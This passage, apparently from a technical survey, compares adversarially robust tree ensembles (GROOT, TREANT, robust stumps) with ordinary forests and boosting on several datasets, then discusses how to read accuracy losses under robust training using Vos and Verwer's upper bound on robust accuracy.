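| Data and budget | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosting | GROOT forest | Worst-case-split forest | Worst-case-split boosting | Boosted stumps, robust loss |
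|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 0.05 | 97 → 86 | 93 → 84 | 97 → 86 | 95 → 88 | 95 → 87 | 94 → 83 |
| Malware infections, 0.007 | 58 → 41 | 56 → 45 | 59 → 58 | 60 → 57 | 59 → 46 | 60 → 60 |
| Ionosphere, 0.04 | 92 → 83 | 85 → 80 | 94 → 92 | 94 → 88 | 91 → 80 | 92 → 90 |
| German credit, 0.06 | 73 → 70 | 69 → 66 | 70 → 69 | 74 → 71 | 73 → 70 | 73 → 72 |
| Payment fraud, 0.00015 | 77 → 10 | 76 → 3 | 77 → 76 | 76 → 73 | 74 → 41 | 78 → 78 |
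| Census income, 0.0033 | 85 → 84 | 81 → 81 | 85 → 84 | 85 → 85 | 85 → 85 | 85 → 85 |

GROOT and the robust stumps were the most robust overall, and GROOT was much faster to train. On the fraud data, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and the stumps took 47 minutes. On the 351 rows of the ionosphere data, GROOT took half a second and TREANT took 48 minutes. On wine, German credit and census income, ordinary forests did about as well as the robust ones once Gerlach and colleagues had tuned their settings for robustness. Special training may therefore help little when the budget is this small and the data are easy.

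The fraud results are the most striking but need caution. The budget was meant to make an ordinary forest lose a tenth of its correct predictions, yet this forest lost almost seven-eighths, and the study does not explain the gap. The stumps have equal ordinary and robust accuracy, but so would a model that always predicts the more common class. Gerlach and colleagues suspected that some of their ordinary boosted ensembles gained robustness this way. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show whether the stumps did too.

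Hsu and colleagues explored switching between trees instead of making any one tree robust. Many different sparse trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data. When the researchers edited inputs to fool the best tree, the trees that differed most from it on unedited inputs tended to get more of the edited inputs right. A company that detects an attack could therefore switch to another tree without retraining. But the replacement has its own weak points, and the defence works only after someone notices the attack. Releasing many different trees also makes it easier to reconstruct the training data.

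### When robustness costs accuracy

If robust training raises robustness without reducing accuracy, the old thresholds were needlessly close to the data. The 2s and 6s are a clear case. Their average minimal distance rose fivefold, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. An ensemble could have avoided most of the flips at the old distances and kept its ordinary accuracy.

This doesn't prove that every flip within the new budget was an error. Robust accuracy is measured against the original label, and a budget of 0.3 allows changes large enough to make that label wrong for some digits. A real change of class is much less likely within the budget of 0.00015 used on the fraud data. If the GROOT forest's robust accuracy doesn't come from favouring the common class, most of the flips it avoids were probably genuine errors by the ordinary forest.

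A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may be too small to draw a boundary that is both accurate and robust, or the budget may be so wide that it includes real changes of class. Training a larger model with the same budget helps to separate these explanations. On cod-rna, robust training to minimise the bound reduced accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for one-split trees but only 3.5 for trees with four levels, which were also slightly more robust. Part of the drop for one-split trees therefore came from the simplicity of the model. On the diabetes data, deeper trees had the same accuracy after robust training (72.7%) as one-split trees trained on the exact loss, and their robust accuracy was lower.

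When a larger model doesn't help, another check is Vos and Verwer's (2021) upper limit on the robust accuracy that any model can reach on a given dataset. Allowed edits can move some pairs of rows with different labels to the same point. A model can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one row in the pair. The program finds the largest number of such pairs that share no rows, and any model must fail on at least that many rows.

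In the ten-row example, the plus at 5.1 conflicts with all five minuses. Every conflicting pair includes that plus, so the largest set of pairs that share no row has one pair, and no model can get more than nine rows right under attack. The threshold at 6.6 gets nine right, so neither a deeper tree nor better training could improve on it. If the limit had been ten, the missed row would have been due to the model or the training method.

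A low limit means that the budget and the labels conflict, but it doesn't prove that edits within the budget change the true class. Wrong or random labels also lower the limit. A high limit can mislead on a small dataset, because more rows might reveal more conflicts.

Interpreting a conflict requires knowing the true labels of the rows involved and of the inputs between them. If the true class changes at 5, the original threshold was correct and robust training made the model worse, because it now misclassifies every true plus between 5 and 6.6. But if the plus at 5.1 is a recording error and the true class changes at 6.6, the original threshold was wrong and robust training corrected it. The training data, the budget and both robust accuracy scores are the same in both cases.
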